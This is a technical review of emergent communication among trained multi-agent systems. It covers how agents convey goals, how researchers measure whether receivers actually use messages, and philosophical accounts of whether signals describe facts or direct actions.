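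Whether the average is a good choice for the team depends on the scoring. If the penalty grew with the square of the distance to each goal, the halfway point would give the best total score. But if a task counts as done only when the agent arrives, the average fails both senders. Either way, the group does not appear to settle on a goal, because the two senders keep their separate goals and only the receiver combines them. A team that represented one goal for that agent would need some way to notice the conflict and choose. Training never required this, so the test is weak evidence about what such agents could learn. It does show that agents can learn to communicate goals without learning to reconcile them.

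Mordatch and Abbeel also switched off the symbols and varied what the agents could see:

- When agents could see one another's positions and gaze, the holder of a goal looked at the landmark, and the other agent went there.
- When gaze was hidden, the holder moved towards the landmark itself and the other agent followed, although the holder received no explicit reward for going there.
- When the other agent could neither see nor hear the holder, the holder pushed it to the landmark.

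In some ways the gestures are cleaner evidence than the symbols. The guesses about goals came from the part of the network that processes symbols, so a glance at a landmark is unlikely to have improved them. The task alone seems to have been enough to make agents convey goals by looking at things and leading other agents.

Pushing differs from pointing and leading because the agent being pushed needs no information about the goal. An observer who watched only the outcome would see two agents reliably achieve a goal together, even though only one of them has the goal and no message passes between them. Goal-directed behaviour by a group therefore does not imply that its members share the goal. When agents point or lead, one agent does pass the goal to another, but a search of only the symbol channel would find 0 bits of information about it.

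### A questioner with a task

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, removed the reward for predicting goals. One agent, the answerer, sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible objects. The other agent, the questioner, has the private task of naming the values of two of these attributes in a given order, such as colour and then shape. The agents take turns sending one symbol, twice each, and the questioner then answers. Both agents receive 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise.

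The agents trained on 80% of the objects. Kottur and colleagues then tested them on the rest, using three versions of the game.

| Version | Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers first round | Seen objects, both values right | Unseen objects, both right | Unseen objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabularies | 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
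| One symbol per attribute and per value | 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| Smallest vocabulary | 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

All three versions give perfect scores on familiar objects, but they differ greatly in how the questioner conveys the task to the answerer. With large vocabularies, the answerer mostly ignores the questions. Its two symbols allow 64 × 64 = 4,096 replies, far more than it needs to give every object its own code. The questioner uses the code to identify the object and picks out the two values it needs. The pair completes the task every time, even though the answerer uses little information about what the task is.

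In the second version, the questioner's first symbol conveys which two attributes it needs, but not their order. There are six possible tasks and three such symbols, so if the tasks are equally likely, the symbol carries 1.58 of the 2.58 bits needed to identify the task. The questioner doesn't need to send the last bit because it can order the values itself. As with the silent agents of Mordatch and Abbeel, the message contains only the part of the goal that the partner needs. The answerer still has 12 × 12 = 144 possible replies, enough to identify any of the 64 objects without knowing the task, so a shortage of replies cannot fully explain why the pair began to communicate the task.

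In the third version it can. Four symbols in two rounds allow only 16 replies, which is too few to identify the training objects, so the answerer has to know what the questioner wants to find out. The answerer also has no memory of the first round, so each of the questioner's symbols has to be understood on its own. The questioner came to use one symbol for shape, one for colour and one for style. Most of the remaining errors on unseen objects came from the answerer, which gave the wrong value in reply to the right question. The questioner's code for the task therefore carried over to new objects better than the overall score suggests.

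These experiments support the claim that an agent can learn to convey its goal when it is rewarded only for the outcome. They also show that success is poor evidence that it has done so. When one agent knows the goal and the other knows the facts, either can send what it knows to the other, depending on what the channel allows.

An agent also needs a reason to disclose what it wants, and a common interest can provide one. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divide a pool of three kinds of item, and each has its own hidden values for them. They can exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty, do not bind the sender and cannot be checked. When the agents shared the sum of their rewards, they obtained 99% of the best possible total with this channel and 95% without it. When each agent kept its own reward, they obtained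 75% with the channel and 77% without it. Cao and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the hidden values from the messages and the item pool. For the agents with a common reward, it predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, against a baseline of 20%, but the first agent's only 26% of the time. For the selfish agents, the figures were 25% and 21%. This model had no part in the agents' training, so they were not rewarded for making their values predictable. The disclosure was also one-sided, with the second agent revealing its values and the first combining them with its own to propose a division.

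### Goals and intentions in recent work

Later studies mostly do not reward agents for predicting goals. In some, agents learn what to communicate during training, while in others, messages are designed to include the sender's intentions.

In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained agents whose networks shared no parameters, using only the reward from a foraging game. Two agents on a small grid each see the score of one item, and they succeed if they pick up the higher-scoring item together. At each step an agent can send one of four symbols. The agents succeeded in more than 95% of episodes, and a simple classifier could recover the items' scores and positions from the messages at rates above chance.

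Neither agent starts with a goal that it could communicate. Each sees the score of one item, and only a comparison of the two scores determines which item to pick up. An agent that sees a score near the top or bottom of the range can make a good guess alone. When both scores were high, which made guessing harder, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time. Agents trained without messages succeeded 60% of the time if they could see each other and 40% if they could not, presumably because those that could see each other learned something from each other's movements. Like the gestures in Mordatch and Abbeel's world, this suggests that symbols are only one of the ways agents get the relevant information from each other.

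Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues point out that Mordatch and Abbeel's agents do not coordinate their actions to achieve a shared goal. That fairly describes most of the episodes above, where the shared reward is a sum over separate tasks that one agent can complete alone. In the foraging game, the pair must act on the same item at the same time, but even there the two agents need not share a code. Two agents trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time together, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time. With three agents in training, success with a copy rose to 94.4%. Kondylidis and colleagues found the same pattern in much simpler learners, and it shows that a shared network can hide whether agents would learn a common code on their own.

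*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) directly compares free and designed messages. Two agents with limited sight must occupy two different goal cells on a grid. In one version, each agent sends a single bit and learns through training how to use it. In the other, an agent uses its own policy to simulate its next three steps, and a second network compresses them into a message. The table gives the success rates.

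| Grid | No messages | Free one-bit message | Message from an imagined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The comparison is uneven because a plan message has eight parts with eight possible symbols each, so it can carry up to 24 bits. Extra capacity alone would not have made the free protocol succeed, since nearly all the larger free messages that Hill and colleagues tried failed to reach even 1% success. But the difference in results cannot be attributed to intentions alone. Training used only the task reward, with no term for predicting goals or for matching the imagined steps to what the agent later did. The designers call the message an intention because of where it comes from in the network. They did not test whether it identifies the cell that the sender is heading for, and on a large grid three steps will often fall short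 of that cell.

Hill and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent could see only its teammate's goal, so that neither could succeed without being told where to go. Free messages failed to develop. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did very well in a similar situation, but they had a reward for predicting goals, a shared network, and error signals that passed through the symbols. Hill and colleagues worked with little computing power. Any of these differences could explain the failure, though the results of Kottur and Cao show that a reward for prediction is not always necessary.

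In two studies from 2026, the designers specify that messages will contain intentions. In *IntNet* (2026), a system for cooperative driving, each vehicle predicts its own policy over several future steps and shares a summary of the prediction. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent in a path-finding task an "intent", a list of five numbers that express how strongly it favours each possible next move. The agents include their intents in their messages and revise these intents over several rounds before they move. They first learn to imitate expert moves and then train on a team reward, without any reward for predicting goals. Such a reward would add little, because each agent already observes where its neighbours are trying to go.

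The intents concern only the next move, but unlike the other private information in this section, they are settled through the exchange of messages. Suppose two agents meet in a narrow corridor and need to swap ends. One has to go while the other waits, and it doesn't matter which. If each chooses independently with equal probability, they make compatible choices half the time. Vyaltsev and colleagues start the agents with random intents, and after four rounds of messages the choices are compatible 94.8% of the time. After twelve rounds the figure is 99.9%, and each agent still goes first in roughly half the cases. Neither agent knew at the start which of them would go first, so neither could have reported it to the other.

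## Whether the receiving agent uses the message

If a classifier can recover an agent's hidden values from its messages, as in Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, the messages contain information about those values. For a goal to affect the team through messages, another agent must also behave differently because of what it receives. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) separate these two conditions in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* and show that agents can meet the first without the second.

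Take the sequences of messages m̄, observations ō and actions ā that belong to one agent in an episode. The agent shows positive signaling if m̄ is statistically dependent on ō or on ā. A receiver with policy π shows positive listening if, for some message m from another agent,

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖_τ > 0.

Here o is what the receiver observes, and the zero vector 0 stands for no message. The double bars denote the distance between the course of behaviour we would expect with a message and the one we would expect without it.

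Signaling depends on the sender's policy and listening on the receiver's, so one doesn't guarantee the other. In the two-state Lewis game, a sender can signal a full bit to a receiver that always does act 1. Lowe and colleagues found that trained agents also signaled to receivers that ignored the messages, even though the reward gives the sender no reason to develop a code that nobody uses.

### Messages that predict actions but influence no one

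The agents play matrix games. In each round, two agents each choose one of two, four or eight actions, and a table for each agent gives its payoff for every combination. The payoffs are new random numbers in every round, so the agents have only partly common interests. Both agents see both tables and exchange one symbol each before they act. They choose from 4, 6 or 10 symbols, depending on the size of the game. Sending a symbol does not directly affect the payoffs.

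Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. They used natural logarithms, so one bit equals 0.693 nats. The table gives the results for four ways of training the agents.

| Training | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
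| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the scrambled version, each agent received a random symbol throughout training instead of the one its partner had sent. The messages could not influence anyone, yet they predicted the sender's actions about as well as in normal training. The agents also earned about the same in 2×2 games, 1.42 per round with scrambling and 1.43 without.

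The cause is the structure of the sender's network. Each agent normally has one network whose hidden layers feed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. The action output is linear, so the last hidden layer has to separate situations that call for different actions. The message output takes the same layer as its input, so even with random weights it will tend to differ between those situations.

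Suppose a number h in that layer is +1 when the agent is about to do act 1 and −1 when it is about to do act 2, with each act equally likely. If random weights give symbol A a score of 0.5h and symbol B −0.5h, and the network chooses each symbol with probability proportional to e raised to its score, the agent sends A 73% of the time before act 1 and 27% of the time before act 2. Its messages then carry 0.16 bits of information about its actions, although no reward has shaped the message output.

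The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Leaving the message output untrained changed the effect little, while giving messages their own network removed most of it. Lowe and colleagues say that a separate network removes the effect completely, which slightly overstates the result for the 4×4 games, where about a quarter of the effect remained. They found the same pattern with a different learning algorithm in repeated games, where agents remembered the previous five rounds.

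The information that leaked by accident wasn't useful to the partner. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an agent's action from what its partner observed. Removing the message hardly reduced the classifiers' accuracy, because the payoff tables already showed most of what the message revealed. This limits how far the result generalises, since a receiver that cannot see its partner's private goal has more reason to use the message than these agents had.

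### Measuring the influence of a message

Lowe and colleagues propose a more direct measure of listening, the causal influence of communication. The one-step version works as follows:

1. Draw a new game and fix what both agents observe.
2. For each possible message m, take from the sender's policy the probability p(m) of sending it.
3. Give the receiver each message in turn and record the probability p(a|m) of each action a.
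4. Set p(a, m) = p(a|m) p(m), and add these up over messages to get p(a).
5. Compute Σ p(a, m) ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ] over all actions and messages, and average the result over many games.

Suppose the sender is equally likely to send A or B, and the receiver does act 1 with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B. Overall, it does act 1 with probability 0.55. The terms for acts 1 and 2 are 0.222 and −0.075 after A, and −0.101 and 0.230 after B. They add up to 0.275 nats, or 0.40 bits. If the receiver did act 1 with the same probability after either message, every logarithm would be zero, so the influence would be zero too.

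Computing the influence separately for each game matters because pooling the games can hide it. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, measures how well one agent's message predicts the other's action across all games. If message A calls for act 1 in half the games and act 2 in the rest, this pooled measure can be zero even though the receiver follows every message.

The printed algorithm can also miss the receiver's dependence on a message, because it weights messages by how likely the sender is to send them in that game. In a perfect Lewis code, the sender always sends A in state 1. So p(A) = 1, p(a) equals p(a|A), and the computed influence is zero, although the receiver depends entirely on the message. Giving all the messages equal weight fixes this, and the perfect two-state code then scores ln 2, or 0.693.

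The published results have another peculiarity.

| Game | Possible messages | Lowest influence | Average influence | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

Lowe and colleagues say the lowest value means that messages have no effect. Their algorithm should give zero in that case, but the figures are ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, which they don't explain. The published values seem to include an extra ln M, where M is the number of possible messages. This would happen, for example, if the calculation weighted all messages equally but left the factor 1/M out of p(a, m) inside the logarithm. Each logarithm would then become ln [p(a|m) / p(a)] + ln M.

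If so, the real influence is the amount above the floor, which averages 0.022 in the 2×2 games, or about 3% of the maximum for two actions. The 89.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 2% of the inflated floor is 0.028. The influence on a receiver could stay below that even if half the messages gave it a 39% chance of doing act 1 and the other half a 61% chance. The low average and the scrambling experiment are better evidence that these agents hardly used the messages.

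### Why switching off the channel can mislead

A simpler test is to switch off the channel after training and see whether the team does worse. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on this test, because neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, even if the missing messages carried no information.

For example, suppose a receiver always gets exactly one symbol, and every symbol adds 2 to its score for act 1, which training has offset with a constant of −2 elsewhere in the network. The receiver ignores which symbol it gets, but without a symbol its score for act 1 drops by 2 and its behaviour may collapse. The formal definition above compares a message with a vector of zeros, so it would count this receiver as listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) gives a stricter definition, in which an agent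 listens "with sensitivity s" if at least s alternative messages would have changed its action.

Training one team with a channel and another without it avoids the unfamiliar input, and Lowe and colleagues recommend this for comparing algorithms. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the channel also adds capacity to the network, which may help agents learn even if they never communicate. Training with scrambled messages is a better control, since it keeps the extra capacity and removes only the information. If the team with a channel scores no better than the team without one, it may still be communicating, because the other team may have learned a convention that lets it coordinate without messages.

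Replacing a message with another real message changes its content but keeps the input familiar to the receiver. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports results from a game with a private target, in which the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none. Replacing the message while keeping the state the same changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. This is a clear example of a receiver using the message, but the game was designed to require it, so the result doesn't show how common this is.

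In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replace a message with one about a different problem to separate the effect of its content from the effect of receiving any message. Switching off the channel would measure only the two effects combined. They studied language models that pass internal activations to each other, but the method also applies to agents that invent a code. On one set of arithmetic problems, adding the channel lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and using the right message instead raised it by 5.17. The receiver was using the content, but the harm from receiving any message slightly outweighed the benefit. On harder problems, the channel raised accuracy by 15.00 points, of which 8.33 remained when the message was about a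 different problem.

In the arithmetic test, the receiver did no worse with a message it had generated itself, using the same amount of computation, than with the sender's. It scored 2 points higher with its own message, which is within the margin of error. So a receiver can use a message's content without benefiting from the fact that another agent sent it.

### Delayed effects and longer tasks

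One-step influence also misses messages that affect only later actions. Suppose a robot is three steps from a junction when it receives a message about which of two rooms to enter. It will move forward next whichever room the message specifies, so the one-step influence is zero, even though the message determines which room the robot enters.

The original definition of positive listening covers this case because it compares whole courses of behaviour. Cope and Schoots simplify it to compare only immediate actions, arguing that the future can differ only if the present action does. Their argument holds for an agent without memory but fails for a robot that remembers the message, unless we count what the robot stores as part of its action.

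Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, score the influence of an agent's action by replacing it, simulating the next several steps with every agent following its own policy, and measuring how far the teammates' states diverge. They prove that if the replacement makes no difference after one step but does after d steps, a one-step score is zero, while a score that covers d steps is positive. The same reasoning applies to replacing a message. However, the simulation relies on a learned model of the world, whose errors carry over into the score. Yu and colleagues also point out that strong influence can be harmful, as when one agent forces a teammate off a good route.

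Recent studies of longer tasks mostly avoid simulation and measure the outcome of the whole episode, including delayed effects. In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025), one agent can see where a reward is buried on a grid, and another has up to 1,000 steps to dig for it. After training, Yoshida and Taniguchi replaced the messages with random values in one test and with zeros in another, and performance fell significantly both times. Because both replacements lowered performance, it is less likely that an unfamiliar input caused the drop, but the tests don't show which messages mattered or when.

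Vyaltsev and colleagues ran more specific tests on their path-finding agents, whose messages combine an evolving intent about the next move with other learned features. Removing the other features did little harm. Large teams succeeded far less often in mazes when the messages left out the intent. The same happened when each agent kept updating its intent privately but sent only the random starting value. In that second test, neighbours still received an intent, so the team must depend on how the intents change during the exchange. As Vyaltsev and colleagues note, these tests show what the trained agents rely on but don't measure how well agents trained without these messages would do.

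*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) provides less direct evidence. Hu and Krishnamachari treat the reward gained through communication as a measure of positive listening, and report gains of 1.44 in a predator-prey game and 1.00 in a tree-felling game. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the messages' content from the other effects of having a channel. They also describe an episode in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and a second agent, which cannot see, immediately turns round and heads for the prey. This is more direct evidence that the receiver uses the message, but it is a single episode, with no comparison in which the message was replaced.

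Occasional use of messages can also go unnoticed in whole-episode scores. In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (2024), agents did just as well with random noise in the channel whenever the situation required no coordination. Researchers therefore need to measure a message's effect when it could matter.

More communication does not imply that the receiving agents use it more, either. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of more capable language models wrote more to each other but earned no higher reward from it. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results, so the messages were informative but largely redundant, as in the matrix games.

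Some designers train agents directly to respond to messages. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards messages for changing the receiver's policy, compared with no message. After such training, a high influence score results partly from the added term, much as the reward for guessing goals made goals easier to find in the messages of Mordatch and Abbeel's agents. A receiver could also satisfy the term by reacting the same way to every message.

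### Goals that nobody reads

Messages can reveal an agent's goal in the same way that they can reveal its actions. If an agent pursues a private goal, the layers that choose its actions have to distinguish between its possible goals. If the message output shares those layers, the messages will tend to reveal the goal. An observer could then read each agent's goal from its messages even in a team where no agent uses the messages it receives and each pursues only its own task.

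The risk is probably smaller when the sender cannot act on the goal alone, like the warehouse robot that needs its partner to lift the crate. Its action layers are then less likely to learn to distinguish goals. But even an untrained network's messages vary somewhat with its inputs, so they may still carry some goal information. Retraining the same team with scrambled messages would show how much. If a classifier recovers the goal equally well from the retrained team's messages, its success with the original messages is not evidence of communication.

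We can test whether the receiver uses the goal in a message by substituting a message that the sender would send for a different goal, keeping everything else the receiver observes the same, and following its behaviour to the end of the task. If its behaviour does not change, the message does not affect what the receiver does in that situation, even if an observer can accurately read the goal from it. The receiver might still use the message in other situations. For example, an agent may ignore its partner's messages while it can see where the partner is heading, but start to use them once the partner is out of sight.

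## When a signal represents a goal and not only a fact

A message can carry information about a goal, and a receiver can use that information, without the message representing the goal. A representation can fail, as when a forecast of rain is false or an order goes unfulfilled. Mutual information only measures how closely two things vary together, so neither kind of failure applies to it.

In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch illustrates the difficulty with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Vervets occasionally give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. The call therefore varies with the presence of cheetahs as well as leopards, so in terms of information it correctly indicates "leopard or cheetah", even though we would like to call its use for a cheetah a mistake. Any apparent mistake disappears in this way if we add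 its cause to the list of things the signal indicates.

### Content as a change in probabilities

Skyrms defines the content of a signal as the full list of changes it makes to the probabilities of states. For a state s and a signal m, the entry is log₂ [p(s|m) / p(s)]. This is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and minus infinity if it rules the state out. The amount of information in a signal, as defined earlier, is the average of these entries weighted by p(s|m). Godfrey-Smith notes that Skyrms also gives each signal a similar list for the receiver's acts.

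*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes a game with a faulty signal. Males are of high or low quality and can display to females. If a pair does not mate, each gets a payoff of 1. If they mate, the male gets 2, and the female gets 2 if he is of high quality and 0 if he is not. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. All high-quality males display, but so do some low-quality ones. Females mate with half the males that display and with none of the others.

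Suppose a third of males are high quality and all of them display, as do half of the low-quality males. Neither sex can then do better by changing only its own behaviour. A display is equally likely to come from either kind of male, since 1/3 = 2/3 × 1/2.

| | Probability before the signal | Probability after a display | Entry in Skyrms's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male is of high quality | 1/3 | 1/2 | +0.585 |
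| Male is of low quality | 2/3 | 1/2 | −0.415 |
| Female mates | 1/3 | 1/2 | +0.585 |
| Female does not mate | 2/3 | 1/2 | −0.415 |

The state and act entries match only because of the numbers chosen. Neither list is a statement that could be true or false. Skyrms allows for statements as a special case, in which a signal that rules out some states has the content that one of the others obtains. But Birch shows that such a statement can never be false, because the signal would have to occur in a state it rules out, and a signal rules out a state only if it never occurs there.

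Skyrms also defines misinformation: a signal carries it if the signal makes the actual state less likely or some other state more likely. This definition covers a display by a low-quality male, but it is too broad. In the partly pooled three-state code, signal A counts as misinformation when the actual state is 1, because it raises the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. Shea and colleagues regard a signal like this as true but incomplete, because it leaves open whether the state is 1 or 2.

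### Two accounts that allow for error

Birch's remedy is to define a signal's content as the set of states it would leave possible at the nearest separating equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, each state has its own signal, which the sender uses only in that state. The nearest such equilibrium is the one closest to the players' current strategies or, if the game has none, the one that requires the smallest change to the game's parameters.

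The display game has no equilibrium in which only high-quality or only low-quality males display. If females accepted every male that displayed, a low-quality male would gain 1 from mating at a cost of 1/2, so all the low-quality males would display. Raising their cost to 1 would remove the incentive and leave only high-quality males displaying. Getting only low-quality males to display would need a larger change. On Birch's account, then, a display means "this male is of high quality", and it is false whenever a low-quality male displays.

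Shea and colleagues ask instead which states explain why both players keep using the signal. Their "functional content" applies only at an equilibrium that learning or selection maintains, and only if the receiver responds differently to some other signal. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find each player's baseline, the average payoff when the receiver ignores signals and always does whichever single act is best for it.
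2. For each state in which the sender uses signal m, work out both players' average payoffs from the receiver's response. Give the state a weight of zero unless both payoffs exceed the baselines.
3. Give each remaining state the weight x_s = p(s|m) Σ p(a|m) g(a, s), where g(a, s) is the smaller of the two players' gains over baseline from act a in state s.
4. Divide the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1.

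In the display game, a female that ignored displays would do best by never mating, so both baselines are 1. After a display, the female mates half the time. If the male is high quality, he and the female both average 1.5, leaving aside the cost of the display. If he is low quality, the female averages 0.5, which is below her baseline. High quality therefore gets all the weight, and the display's content is the same as on Birch's account.

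The accounts can disagree even when sender and receiver have a common interest, as trained teams do. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, examine the partly pooled code, in which the sender uses A in states 1 and 2, and either B or C in state 3. Suppose the sender uses B in only 1% of state 3 cases, and 99% of the time the receiver responds to A with act 1. In the nearest separating equilibrium, the sender uses A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. On Birch's account B would therefore mean state 2, although the sender uses it only in state 3.

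Functional content gives the more sensible answer, that B means state 3. Skyrms and Barrett agree. They define a signal's content using situations where sender and receiver have a common interest, and an equilibrium that the players' behaviour comes close to. For a team with a shared reward, this means interpreting the code by how the team normally uses it and treating rare departures as errors.

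The functional content of A depends on how the receiver responds to it, however. The baseline success rate in this game is 1/3. If the receiver nearly always answers A with act 1, the pair beats the baseline in state 1 but not in state 2, so A means "state 1" and is false whenever the sender uses it in state 2. If the receiver chooses between acts 1 and 2 by a coin flip, the pair beats the baseline in both states, so A means "state 1 or state 2" and is always true. This difference is defensible, since a receiver that nearly always does act 1 treats A as a sign of state 1. But the sender behaves the same way in both cases, and the pair wins 2/3 of its rounds in both, so an observer cannot work out what A means from the sender or the score.

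### "The state is 1" or "do act 1"

Both accounts assign states to signals, but a goal is something to bring about. In the perfect two-state code, signal A makes both state 1 and act 1 certain, so its two lists of probabilities in Skyrms's scheme, one for states and one for acts, are identical. We could translate A as "the state is 1" or as "do act 1". Godfrey-Smith thinks "do act 1" suits the act side better than a list of probabilities does, because a receiver has no use for information about how likely its own acts have become.

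The two translations differ only when something goes wrong:

| Event | "The state is 1" | "Do act 1" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| In state 2, the sender sends A by mistake and the receiver does act 1 | False | Carried out | 0 |
| In state 1, the sender sends A and the receiver does act 2 by mistake | True | Not carried out | 0 |

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the distinction with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory and in the bag when it is a shopping list. An inventory has descriptive content and a shopping list has directive content. The words may be the same, so the difference must lie in how people use the list. There are several proposals for the corresponding difference in a signalling game.

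Lewis classified signals by who has to deliberate. A signal is a report if the receiver has to work out what to do, and an instruction if the sender does. If both descriptions fit, it is neutral. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) builds this test into the game by letting each player choose whether to deliberate. In state 1, the pair wins only if the sender deliberates and the receiver performs act 1 without deliberating. In state 2, the receiver must deliberate instead of the sender and perform act 2. A pair that learns to win every round has an instruction for state 1 and a report for state 2. Huttegger suggests that vervet calls may divide in the same way. Monkeys that hear the leopard call usually go straight up a tree, while those that hear the snake call stand up and look around before deciding what to do.

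Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports two objections to Huttegger's test, which classifies signals by who deliberates. Kevin Zollman points out that each of Huttegger's signals still carries full information about both the state and the act. Michael Franke objects that linguists do not classify sentences by who deliberated. His own paper, *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012), treats the meanings in Lewis games as apparent hybrids of the two types. The test is also hard to apply to neural networks. Many do the same amount of computation on every input, so it is unclear what would count as deliberating.

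Zollman's proposal uses information instead. A report should carry full information about the state but not the act, and an instruction the reverse. This requires a game with two receivers, who must do different acts. In state 1, receiver P should do act 1 and receiver Q act 2, and in state 2 they should swap. The sender can send each receiver a different signal. Chen describes two kinds of successful code:

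| | Code made of reports | Code made of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | A to both | A to P, B to Q |
| State 2 | B to both | B to P, A to Q |
| P's response | A→1, B→2 | A→1, B→2 |
| Q's response | A→2, B→1 | A→1, B→2 |
| Information in a signal about the state | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information in a signal about the act | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The separation depends on ignoring who received the signal. If we consider only the sender and P, they are playing the ordinary two-state game in both columns, and for P signal A always goes with state 1 and act 1. Zollman's test therefore classifies a code across several receivers, and we can't use it to determine whether a particular message to P is a report or an instruction.

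Chen adds a part to the message that could mark the difference between a statement and a command, as grammar does in "the door is closed" and "close the door". One part of the message tracks a fact about the world, while the other tracks whether that fact is enough to determine the right act or the receiver must also consult something only it can see. Simulated urn learners can acquire this code, but only about a third of the runs that reach a perfect code keep the two parts separate. Chen concedes that the marker could be just another report. The symbol GOTO in Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment isn't this kind of marker, because it contrasts with LOOKAT, another action, and not with a way of stating facts.

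Millikan accepts the ambiguity and argues that simple signals describe and direct at once. A hen's food call brings chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. It succeeds only if there is food, so it also describes food as being there. The call leads the chicks directly to action, without their forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion. Millikan thinks purely descriptive and purely directive representations come later, because an animal can use them only if it can combine facts with goals by inference.

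This fits the two-state game well, because A can fail in both of the ways shown in the table of errors. But Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the proposal, combined with the core of theories like Millikan's, makes every representation both descriptive and directive. If so, we would learn little about a message by calling it directive. We would still need to know whether it directs the receiver to a goal or merely triggers a movement.

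Some signals also have no prior state to report. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish fitting an act to a state of the world from fitting one agent's act to another's. In the second case, signals express intentions and direct action more than they describe surroundings. For example, the path-finding agents of Vyaltsev and colleagues used messages to settle which of them would go first down a corridor.

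### Conditions for directive content about a goal

Millikan calls a representation directive if its function is to guide its user to produce the condition that would satisfy it. Its function is the effect that explains why signals of that type persist. A directive can therefore fail often, as most desires do, as long as it succeeds often enough to keep signals of that type in use. In trained agents, a directive signal persists because producing that condition raised the reward during training.

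This definition would cover a signal that makes an agent turn left, if turning left was what earned the reward. To say that a signal directs an agent to a goal, we need evidence about the agent's behaviour as well:

- *Selection of an outcome.* With everything else the same, a different signal leads the receiver to bring about a different outcome.
- *Varied means.* The receiver reaches the same outcome by different actions when its starting point or surroundings differ.
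- *Correction.* If the receiver falls short or something pushes it off course, it acts to close the gap, and it stops when it has reached the outcome.

These conditions are stricter than Millikan's definition. The basic Lewis game cannot meet them, because the receiver acts once and the round ends. "Do act 1" may be a fair translation of A, but it specifies only an act, with no further outcome that the receiver could reach in different ways. A referential game in which the receiver picks one picture fails the conditions for the same reason.

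In Mordatch and Abbeel's world, the green agent receives the message "GOTO, BLUE" and turns towards the blue landmark. The named colour seems to determine the outcome, although replacing BLUE with another colour in an otherwise identical episode would show this more directly. The means of reaching the outcome also vary, at least in a simple way. The agents see the world from randomly rotated viewpoints, so no fixed movement in response to BLUE would reliably take an agent to the blue landmark.

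Correction is less certain. The receiver chooses a new movement at every time step from what it sees, so it would probably return if something knocked it off course. The best test would come after the sender has gone silent, when the receiver would have to rely on its memory of the request. If it returned to the blue landmark, something in the receiver would be maintaining the goal. If it returned only after the sender repeated the request, the correction would depend on both agents, which is relevant to whether the representation belongs to one of them or to both.

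The episodes with conflicting requests are evidence against the strong reading that each request sets a goal. An agent asked to go to two landmarks headed for a point between them. If each request had set a goal, the agent should keep moving after reaching that point, because it would have met neither goal. An agent that settles at the halfway point treats each request as a pull in some direction. Without a conflict, a pull towards the blue landmark and a goal of reaching it would produce the same path.

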